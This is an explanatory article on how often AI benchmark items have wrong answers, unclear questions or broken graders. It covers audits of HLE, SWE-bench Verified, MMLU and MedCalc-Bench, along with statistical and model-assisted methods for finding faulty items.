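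One of the revised items concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. The question asks how often the draft is accepted if the same model does both the drafting and the checking. HLE's original reference answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that computer chips introduce small rounding differences. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, because the question is about the algorithm, not the hardware. Under the original answer, a model that applied the theory correctly would have been marked wrong.

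Only 27% of HLE's questions passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% have wrong answers. In many of the revised items, only the rationale was faulty, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain items include many from engineering and the humanities, because the researchers attempted repairs only in fields where they thought experts could reliably agree on an answer.

To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions. The two right-hand columns cover only the items in which they changed the question or the reference answer:

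| Model | All items, original | All items, HLE-Verified | Changed items, original | Changed items, HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
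| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These scores also suggest that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the question or the answer. Unchanged items can't raise a score, so the gain on the whole set should equal the gain on the changed items multiplied by their share of the set. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed items, which implies that 26% of the items were changed. The other models' gains imply shares between 24% and 29%.

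The corrections left the overall ranking unchanged, but among the changed items GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The faults had also exaggerated some differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8 after the corrections. If the faults had affected all models alike, correcting them would have widened the lead. The stronger models had earned credit on more of the faulty items, perhaps because they were better at guessing what an unclear question meant or had seen the public answers in training.

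Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max's score rose no more than those of competing models, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it. A more general concern is that AI models helped with the checks and suggested some of the repairs. If an expert accepted a wrong answer that several models shared, those models' scores would rise too. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the corrections are right, and the main support for them is the experts' reasoning.

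HLE's physics questions seem to have been especially error-prone. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale, examine the 98 of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The question or reference answer was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in the other eight.

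When the researchers removed the 86 defective questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 41.0% to 64.9%. The order of the three models didn't change, but GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14.

Removing questions that a model always fails will raise its score even if there is nothing wrong with the questions. If GPT-5.6-Sol had earned no points on the 86 questions, removing them would have been enough to raise its original score to 82% on the other 116. The comparison may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol slightly, because the researchers would have missed any faulty question on which it matched the reference answer and another model lost a point for a correct answer.

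### Why estimates for the same exam differ

These estimates for HLE range from 15% to 43%:

| Who checked | Which questions | What counted as a fault | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's makers | Sample of 200 from all subjects | Expert disagreement remaining after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement after review by several experts | 18% |
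| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | A question or answer that needed changing | About 26%, judging by the score gains |
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology | An answer that published research contradicts | 29% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 text-only physics questions, of which they audited 98 | A wrong answer, an ambiguity or a missing assumption | At least 43% |

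Part of the difference comes from subject matter. Zhai and colleagues found that correcting faulty items raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, and least in chemistry and computer science. An estimate for all of HLE should therefore be lower than one for physics alone.

The reported error rate also depends on the standard of proof. Discussions reduced the HLE makers' figure from 25% to 18%, and without them it would have been close to FutureHouse's. The makers reported the two lowest rates and had an obvious interest in doing so. But discussion also removes mistaken objections, so the lower figures aren't necessarily less accurate.

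Auditors also differ about how much a question must specify. One problem in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems that Ansari and colleagues also examined, asks for the energy of a system of interacting spins. Physicists write the equation for such systems in two common ways, which give energies that differ by a factor of four, and the problem doesn't say which to use. Ansari and colleagues counted this as a fault and added the missing equation. An author might reply that specialists know which convention to use. The strength of that defence depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test knowledge of such conventions.

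### Why failed items contain so many faults

The highest fault rates, 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified and 88% for HLE's physics questions, come from audits of items that a model had failed. Faults are bound to be common among such items, even if they are rare in the benchmark as a whole.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of 1,000 candidate items are faulty, and that models fail 95% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones. On average they will fail 47.5 faulty items and 95 sound ones, so a third of the items they fail are faulty. In general, if a share $e$ of items is faulty, and models fail a share $f_1$ of the faulty items and $f_0$ of the sound ones, the faulty share of the failed items is

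$$\frac{e f_1}{e f_1 + (1-e) f_0}.$$

As models improve, $f_0$ falls towards zero, and this share approaches 100% for any benchmark with faults that models can't pass.

HLE's difficulty filter likewise concentrated faults in the questions that went into the benchmark. This concentration helps auditors find more faults per hour of checking. It is misleading only if someone mistakes the fault rate among failed items for the rate in the whole set.

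The published percentages can therefore overstate the problem, as critics of such audits say. The audits support minimum defect rates of 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified and 43% for HLE's text-only physics questions. The true rates could be higher, because neither group of auditors examined the items that the model had passed. Some of those items may have tests that accept an incorrect fix, or a wrong reference answer that matches the model's.

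High fault rates also appear when auditors don't select items by their results. Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath. Ansari and colleagues examined all 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which expert researchers in condensed-matter theory had written, and found 30 (60%) faulty. They also examined 56 of CritPt's 70 problems, regardless of how models had answered them, and found 21 (37.5%) faulty. These two rates each have a sampling error of about 13 percentage points because the samples were small.

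Models can still solve some faulty items, however. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 82.6% on those 56 CritPt problems before the physicists repaired any wording, and 87.5% on the 54 that they kept after repairs, so it evidently filled in many of the missing assumptions correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had reported only 32.3% for the model on the full set of 70. Most of the difference probably came from the reference answers or the grading, because Ansari and colleagues used answers that their own physicists had derived. A model generally loses the point when the reference answer is wrong but may still get an unclear question right, so an audit is more useful if it reports the two faults separately.

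### What reviewers missed the first time

FrontierMath is the strongest evidence of the three against human double-checking, because expert mathematicians reviewed each problem specifically for correctness and ambiguity. SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence, because the developers who checked it only had to judge whether each item was fair. HLE is the weakest, since its wrong answers mostly show what happens when reviewers don't work through the solutions.

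FrontierMath's early estimate of a 5% error rate probably measured mainly the errors that a second review could detect. A benchmark builder whose second review finds few errors needs separate evidence of how many errors the reviewers tend to miss.

By 2026, auditors could use models to find likely errors, an option the original reviewers lacked. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, the best models solved less than 2% of it, so a model's disagreement with a reference answer was almost no evidence of an error. Once models could solve most of the sound problems, repeated disagreement became a good reason to recheck an item. OpenAI and the Yale physicists also began with the items that a strong model kept failing.

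People might have missed fewer faults if they had solved every item blind. For instance, a developer who repaired Pylint from the user's report alone would probably have chosen another function name and failed the test, which would have revealed the fault.

Better checking still depends on finding qualified people. Zhai and colleagues left 28% of HLE unresolved after two rounds of expert work and labelled each of those items with the kind of specialist it would need. Ansari and colleagues excluded 14 of CritPt's 70 problems because they had too few people with the right expertise.

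## Finding faulty items with models and statistics

Experts who recheck a whole benchmark spend most of their time on items that have no faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) calls manual audits very costly and notes that MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. An audit takes less expert time if a program or an AI model first flags suspicious items. Experts then judge the flagged items and check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many faults the flags missed. Epoch AI's 2026 revision of FrontierMath, for example, began with an AI review, and people then checked its flags.

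A flag is only a reason to look at an item. It can come from models' answers, from a pattern in many models' results, or from an AI model that reads the question, the grader and the records of earlier runs.

### Strong models that agree against the reference answer

When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, either the models share a mistake or the reference answer is wrong. On an older, easier benchmark, a wrong reference answer is much more likely than a shared mistake. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. The reference answer was wrong for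 63 of them, and the other six are unresolved.

The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. One question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The reference answer is that both fall, but all the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, since an import is not part of domestic production.

At least 91% of these flags were therefore right, but they missed most of the known errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the reference answers, and the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of the originals. A builder who relied on unanimity would have left the other 51 errors in the test.

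One dissenting model prevents a unanimous flag. If each model independently had a 93% chance of giving the true answer when the reference was wrong, all twelve would do so only 42% of the time. Requiring agreement among, say, eight of the twelve can catch more errors, but it also gives experts more flagged items to judge. Agreement is also a poor way to find unclear questions, because models may interpret them differently. Unclear questions are a substantial share of faulty items. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answers.

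An audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) suggests that questions on which models disagree are also worth checking. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, judged the reference answers to 612 questions without seeing other models' answers. A second AI reviewer, told to defend the reference answer, re-examined every answer that Claude flagged, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the answer.

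| Questions | Number judged | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve tested models had missed them | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve had solved them (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Of the 125 flagged questions, only 22 had a wrong reference answer. Another 100 were ambiguous or had a second option that was equally defensible, and 3 had outdated answers.

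Disagreement can also reveal a bad grader. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark whose grader accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". When strong models all fail such an item, they have solved it but written the answer in a different format.

Models' judgements also help find faulty items in benchmarks other than exams. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) used an ensemble of models to look for wrong labels in four datasets that test factual consistency, meaning whether a text agrees with its source. It found many label errors, and correcting them raised models' scores significantly.

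### Item response theory

Counting how many models reject an answer treats every model's opinion as equally informative, although a strong model's failure is better evidence of a fault than a weak model's. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, takes this into account. It estimates the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every item together, from a table of who answered what correctly. In its four-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ matches the reference answer to an item is

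$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The *difficulty* $b$ is the ability at which the probability is halfway between its lowest value $c$ and its highest value $d$. The *discrimination* $a$ determines how steeply the probability changes around that point. The floor $c$ accounts for lucky guesses, and the ceiling $d$ is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the reference. For a sound question with four options, $c$ is about 0.25 and $d$ is close to 1. If such a question has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, a weak model (ability −2) matches the reference about 26% of the time, an average model (ability 0) 63% and a strong model (ability 2) 99%.

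A wrong reference answer reverses this pattern. Strong models find the true answer and so miss the reference, while weak models sometimes match it by guessing or by making the same mistake as the item's writer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, test for this by fitting the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling $d$ fixed at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls from $c$ towards zero as ability rises. They flag the item if the falling curve fits the results better than the rising one.

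Suppose four weak and four strong models answer a question, and only two of the weak ones match the reference. A rising curve can't give weak models a better chance of matching than strong ones, so it fits these results best when it is flat at 25% for all eight. The probability of these exact results is then 0.25² × 0.75⁶, or about 1.1%. A falling curve can give the weak models a 50% chance and the strong ones almost none, which raises the probability to about 0.5⁴, or 6.3%. The falling curve fits 5.6 times better. With 40 models in the same proportions, it would fit about 5,600 times better if the models made their mistakes independently.

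Faulty items could distort the estimates of models' ability, so Land and Bikel first estimate ability from items on which the generally stronger models do better. They then hold those estimates fixed and fit every item separately. They applied the method to results from 114 models on seven benchmarks. Three contain mathematics or science questions, and in the other four the model picks the best of several responses to a request.

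The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Excluding subjective items, which have more than one acceptable answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong reference answer. Of all 874, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. In one flagged item, the reference answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from older datasets that the benchmark makers had copied without rechecking.

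These percentages are less certain than they look, because GPT-5.4 judged which items were faulty after reading other models' arguments for and against the reference answers. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many faults accurately but sometimes accepted reference answers for questions that were a matter of taste.

A builder can get most of the benefit without item response theory. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled and 78.6% of the top 874 were mislabelled or subjective. Their own method also needs results from many models. With 29 models instead of 114, the share of real errors among the top 100 fell from 98% to 90%. With seven models it was 71%, slightly below the simple count's share.

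Model results alone can't always distinguish a faulty item from a valid one with a tempting wrong option. The method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Weak models guessed almost at random on these six, while strong models tended to choose the same plausible wrong option, so accuracy fell as models got stronger, as it does when the reference answer is wrong. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they assumed that GPQA's answers were right, so one or two could still be real errors.

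### What remains among the unflagged items

Suppose a builder has 5,000 items, the method flags 300 of them, and Land and Bikel's rates apply. About 243 of the flagged items are mislabelled or subjective, but so are 3% of the other 4,700, or about 141:

| | Items | Problem items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 243 | 81% |
| Unflagged | 4,700 | 141 | 3% |
| Whole set | 5,000 | 384 | 7.7% |

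Experts who judge only the 300 flagged items do 6% of the work of a full review and find 243 problem items, 63% of the total. Removing them lowers the share of problem items from 7.7% to 3.0%. In the earlier comparison, a set of 5,000 items needed a fault rate below about 3.6% to estimate a model's accuracy better than 200 items with 1% faults, so an audit like this could make the larger set the better choice.

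The builder wouldn't know that 141 problem items remained, so the audit needs a random sample of unflagged items. If experts check 200 of them and find six problems, the estimated problem rate is 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, or about 65 to 300 problem items among all the unflagged ones. Experts would still judge only 500 items in total instead of 5,000.

The sample is also useful because a rate from another benchmark can't replace a check of the builder's own items. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the items in one set of difficult chat comparisons but less than 1% in most of the mathematics sets.

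### Auditing the instructions, grader and run records of agent tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with tools such as a code editor. An item that tests an agent has more parts that can be faulty, usually written instructions, a reference solution, a grading program and a computing environment with files and software. Each part can look fine by itself and still conflict with another.

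*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that gives all these parts to a language model and asks it to look for conflicts. The researchers tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. They found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task told the agent to analyse one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used another. A different task asked for a list of drugs as chemical formulas in a text notation called SMILES, but its grader looked for drug names such as "Foscarnet".

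Reviewers easily miss such conflicts when they already know how a task is supposed to work. In BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, one reference solution leaves out two samples that the instructions never mention. Human experts had revised 17 of the 50 tasks without noting this problem, but Tu and colleagues used five models, and all five detected it.

The experts' revisions allow a rough test of how much BenchGuard misses. They covered 24 separate issues, of which the best single model found 13 and the five models together found 20. Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost less than $15. Using more models also produces more reports to read, and these five produced 383, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions, and they reduced the strongest of these to five groups of probable defects. Judging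 whether a report is right can take much longer if the answer depends on scientific convention.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks, meaning that even an expert in the field could not reliably work out what would pass. The rate was lowest for mathematics, at 13.2%, and exceeded 40% for medicine and for AI safety.

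When Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of the major issues by hand, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, about 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major issue. But the reviewed issues came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about the medical and safety sets with the highest rates.

The auditor can also read *run records*, which show each step an agent took and how the grader responded. These reveal problems that appear only when the task runs, such as a missing program. Across eight benchmarks, using run records raised the share of tasks with a reported major issue by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 such issues from SWE-bench Verified (92%), although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 98%.

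Without run records, the auditor reported major issues in only 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items, whereas OpenAI's audit had found 82 faulty ones. The 21 included the Pylint and SymPy items that OpenAI used as examples. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, an audit with run records found 14 of 21 issues that the benchmark's maintainers had independently repaired.

Removing flagged items from SWE-bench Verified changed some rankings considerably. When Wang and colleagues removed every task for which the auditor had reported a major or minor issue, the top systems' scores rose by about 11 to 13 points. The first three systems kept their places, but one system further down rose by eight places and another fell by eight. When they removed only the tasks with major issues, scores rose by about five points and most systems moved by no more than two places. Many of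 the larger ranking changes therefore came from removing tasks with only minor issues, which a skilled programmer could have worked around and which reviewers confirmed less often.

### When models share a mistake

All these methods are weakest when the models and the reference answer are wrong in the same way. The models then match the reference, so the item isn't flagged and stays in the test. Models can also agree on a wrong answer when the reference is right. An expert then spends some time checking the item, but this does no lasting harm if the expert notices the models' mistake.

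*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such shared mistakes to overlapping training data and similar training objectives. When one model gives a plausible wrong answer, others often give it too, whereas the errors of people in a crowd partly cancel because people have different experiences.

Models can also make the same mistake because they received the same instructions. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 company reports for debt covenants, the conditions that lenders attach to loans. All four read the same selected passages under the same rules. When other models read a sample of the reports in full, about one in twenty of those that all four had labelled negative contained a qualifying covenant. All 16 errors in the sample came from a shared rule, such as which passages to read. A benchmark auditor can avoid some of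 these errors by giving models the complete item and varying the instructions.

Agreement among answers is much weaker evidence that they are correct when the questions are hard. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that eight candidate answers to medical questions were unanimous more than half the time on three ordinary benchmarks, and that 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Some of those may have been correct answers to questions with faulty references, but probably not most. Unanimous disagreement with the reference answer is therefore a strong sign of a fault in MMLU, but a much weaker one in a benchmark near the limit of what models can do, where expert checking also costs the most.

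Outside evidence helps tell the two cases apart. When shown documents that contradicted their unanimous answer, the models abandoned 14% to 27% of wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of correct ones. Merely telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers. This raises some doubt about the second reviewer in *From Small to Large*, which had instructions to defend the reference answer and overturned only 11 of 136 flags.

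Model judges can miss errors that people see. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older image classifier got wrong. A human annotator who did not see the existing labels disagreed with about 10% of them, while two AI judges found errors in only 4%. Human experts should therefore check a random sample of unflagged items, and they should answer each item before they see the reference answer.

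### When auditors check only failures

An audit that starts from models' failures can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked correct. Its corrections therefore nearly always raise scores.

Checking only the items a model fails can inflate its corrected score. Suppose a model matches 4,000 of 5,000 reference answers, a score of 80%. Experts check the 1,000 failures and find 200 in which the model was right and the reference was wrong, which raises the score to 84%. Suppose also that in 120 of the 4,000 matches, or 3%, the model repeated a wrong reference answer. Checking the matches too would lower the score to 81.6%, removing more than half of the apparent gain.

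Flagging only the items that every model fails also misses most faults. Guo tested 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people had since relabelled. Among the 1,892 images that every classifier got wrong, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. But those images contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, because at least one classifier had matched each of the others.

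Some audits also examine items that models got right. *From Small to Large* included 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, and the auditor flagged none of them. With a sample of that size, the rate of such flags among solved questions could still be as high as 6%, and it would not include errors that the auditor shared with the models. Wang and colleagues also checked whether run records led their auditor to blame the benchmark whenever an agent failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, the agent had passed a fair number of the flagged tasks. Tu and colleagues report that correcting the defects in ScienceAgentBench raised some models' scores and lowered others.

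### When models help correct their own exam

A model that helps decide which answers are right may favour the answers it would have given. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on models released up to September 2026. Most had weakened or disappeared, but AI judges' tendency to prefer their own output had become stronger.

Hiding the tested models' answers from the auditor removes only part of this bias, because the auditor's own answer can still influence its judgment. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same alternative answer to 94 of the questions that all twelve had missed. The flag was upheld for 59 of these, and in 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer. The models and the reviewer may have been right, but another model's agreement can't establish that.

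Leaving one model out of the audit doesn't solve the problem either. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and got almost the same list of suspicious items. GPT-5.4's own answers therefore had no large effect on the list, but mistakes it shares with the other 113 models still could have. The best protection is for experts to make the final decision from evidence that doesn't depend on a model, such as a proof, a published measurement or a program they have run. Where that is too expensive, a builder can publish scores on both the original and the corrected set, so readers can see which models gained from the corrections.

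Confirmed errors can also help detect contamination, because a model that matches many of them may have seen the benchmark in training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, whose scores are used to train other models, matched 78% of the reference answers that Land and Bikel's method had flagged in the preference benchmarks, while similar models matched 38%. Either contamination or training that tuned the model too closely to such benchmarks could explain the gap.

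### What automated checking does to the cost of rigour

AI models have become much better at finding errors in technical work, and much cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often models detect known errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five out of six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for which a model could find half the errors fell about 90-fold over the past year.

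The 99% applies to papers with one known error, and models found a smaller share of the errors in papers with several. Finding an error in a paper's methods also differs somewhat from noticing that a benchmark question has two defensible answers. Still, the BenchGuard and Wang audits used models from before July 2026, so current models would probably miss fewer faults.

Wang and colleagues' audit cost about $0.60 per task, or $3,000 for 5,000 items. If an expert's judgement costs $50 per item, having experts review all 5,000 would cost $250,000. If an automated audit flags 300 items and experts judge those plus 200 unflagged ones, the total is $28,000. If the auditor flags 25.7% of the items, as Wang and colleagues' did, the total rises to about $77,000. Nearly all of that money goes to experts, so making the auditor more precise would save a builder more than making it cheaper.

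Audits are also cheap enough to repeat. A builder can run one before release, when repairs are easiest and no one has published scores, and again whenever stronger models appear. If the models' answers to each item are already recorded, a new statistical analysis costs almost nothing.

Builders can't yet rely on automated checks alone to identify which items need an expert. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when human review was unnecessary. A builder who skips the random sample because a model reported high confidence would therefore have no good estimate of how many faults remain.

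## Large automatically built test sets compared with small verified ones

Whether an automatically built test set's scores are trustworthy depends largely on where its reference answers came from. Builders take these answers from existing records, compute them with a program, or have an AI model write them, and each method has its typical faults.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks, 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31% included material that language models had generated. Many combined several sources.

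### Records, programs and models

Existing records provide realistic items, often with answers that competent people wrote. But those people were writing for another purpose, and copying their work into a benchmark can remove something the item needs. A geometry problem may lose its diagram when a program copies only the text from a web page. A contest problem may ask for a proof, which a grader that compares short final answers can't judge.

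A program can compute answers for as many variations of a question as the builder wants, but a single mistake in it affects every item that uses the faulty step. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports an example in RuleArena Tax, a set of 300 cases in which a model works out a tax bill or refund from written instructions. One instruction is to subtract one line of the form from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers did the subtraction but didn't replace negative results with zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and arrived at a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

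Running the program again doesn't expose such a mistake, because it gives the same wrong answer. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the program is sound. In DeonticBench, another benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, one program counts the exemption for a taxpayer's dependent father twice and omits the taxpayer's own. Each exemption is worth $2,000, so the errors cancel out and the total is correct.

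AI models can write and label questions about almost any text, including texts too irregular for a program to handle. But they sometimes misread a value, invent one that is missing, or answer a question that has no answer. The models under test may also make the same mistakes as the labelling model, in which case the errors raise their scores instead of lowering them.

### Scattered and repeated faults

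A *random* fault, such as a typing error or an occasional misreading, affects one item independently of the others, while a *systematic* fault has a single cause and recurs wherever that cause applies. Two sets with the same share of faulty items can therefore mislead their users in very different ways.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items in 50 categories of 200 each, and 2% of the items are faulty and reject every correct answer. If the faults are scattered at random, each category has about four, and a model that answers everything correctly scores about 98% in each. If one broken script caused all 200 faults in a single category, the same model scores zero in that category and 100% in the other 49. The overall score is 98% either way, but in the second case the breakdown by category wrongly suggests that the model has a severe weakness.

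Systematic faults can also affect some models' scores more than others'. When Xiao and Cai corrected the tax answers and regraded the same responses, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose by 15 cases and Gemma 4 31B's rose by 25, which cut Haiku's lead from 14 cases to four.

On the other hand, systematic faults are easier to find and repair than random ones, which someone has to find and correct separately. An expert who checks a single item in the broken category will notice the problem, and correcting the script repairs all 200 items. The tax error was harder to find because it affected only 9% of items. An expert who checked five of them would have had a 62% chance of missing it, and would have needed to check 32 for a 95% chance of finding it.

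The systematic fault may also be in the grader. One LegalBench task asks for a tax amount, and its scoring program deletes decimal points before reading the number, so it reads $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejects it, although the reference answer is $259,487. Three models received credit on only 8 or 9 of 96 cases. After Xiao and Cai fixed this bug and another that rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero, the same responses received credit on 87 to 91 cases. Reading a few of the rejected answers would probably have revealed the problem.

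Researchers can find some contradictory labels without an expert. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether a series of actions broke a written policy. Xiao and Cai searched one version of its 11,545 test items for identical inputs and found 60 groups with conflicting labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of these items wrong. That is only 0.5% of the set, but the search can't detect wrong labels on inputs that appear once.

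### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can find the relevant facts in a patient description several paragraphs long and use them to calculate a medical score. The LACE score, for example, helps predict death or an unplanned return to hospital after discharge. A patient might receive 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11.

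The benchmark was built using all three methods. Its patient descriptions came from published medical papers, and GPT-3.5 matched each description to one of 55 medical calculators. GPT-4 then extracted the relevant facts, and a script written for each calculator computed the score. This produced 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items. The test items were reviewed by hand, but many faults remained.

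*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the test set in three stages. In the first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each item with its original label and the facts behind that label. The model checked each item five times and could look up scoring rules on the web. In 279 cases (26.6%), it judged the label wrong in at least four of the five runs.

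They then had Gemini calculate each score from scratch, again five times, without seeing the original label. It could search the web, run code, or answer that the score could not be computed. The runs agreed closely enough to produce a new label for 887 items. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% for 220 of these, and the runs agreed that no score could be computed for another 66. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or incomputable. They left out the 160 items on which the runs disagreed, which are probably harder and may well contain more errors.

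Finally, three physicians worked out the answers to 50 items on which the original and new labels disagreed strongly. Each item went to a single physician, who saw neither label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, and the original labels 20%.

These percentages apply only to the disputed items, not to all the original labels. The model sometimes flagged labels that were correct. If the original label was correct in a fifth of all 286 disputed cases, about 229 labels were wrong, or 22% of the test set, before counting any errors among the 160 unresolved items. Only one physician reviewed each item, so the audit can't show how often two physicians would have disagreed.

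The errors came from every stage of the original process. GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one description and extracted a value that no living patient could have. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component twice. Another item required a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. An error in a script can affect every item for that calculator, about 200 on average across the training and test sets, whereas a misreading affects only one.

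Some questions had more than one defensible answer. Many descriptions cover weeks of treatment, but the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Scoring rules also change. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent dose of morphine. For 80 mg of methadone a day, older US guidance gives 960 mg (a factor of 12), while current guidance gives 376 mg (a factor of 4.7), and some states still publish the older conversion. More careful labelling won't resolve such a question unless the builder also specifies the rule.

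The faults had a large effect on scores. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items when Ye and colleagues graded them against the original labels. Their scores were 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected labels, a difference well beyond the sampling error of about ±3 points. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because the 887 items are those on which Gemini gave consistent answers. Other models may find these items easier than average or share some of Gemini's mistakes.

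### What the faulty labels taught a model

MedCalc-Bench also has a training set, so Ye and colleagues could test whether bad labels harm training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts each question several times, and the training makes answers that match the label more likely. Both copies trained on the same 4,593 items with the same settings, but one used the original labels and the other used labels that Gemini had recomputed.

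Both copies of the model started at 28% on the 50 items that the physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy with the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy with recomputed labels averaged 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points. Training on the faulty labels still improved the score, but correcting them more than doubled the gain.

The reported confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points understates the uncertainty in the size of the effect. A difference of 13.5 points on 50 items is about seven items. The interval is narrow because the researchers averaged results from many saved versions of each copy, but they tested every version on the same 50 items. The two sets of labels also differed most on those items, so a large effect was to be expected.

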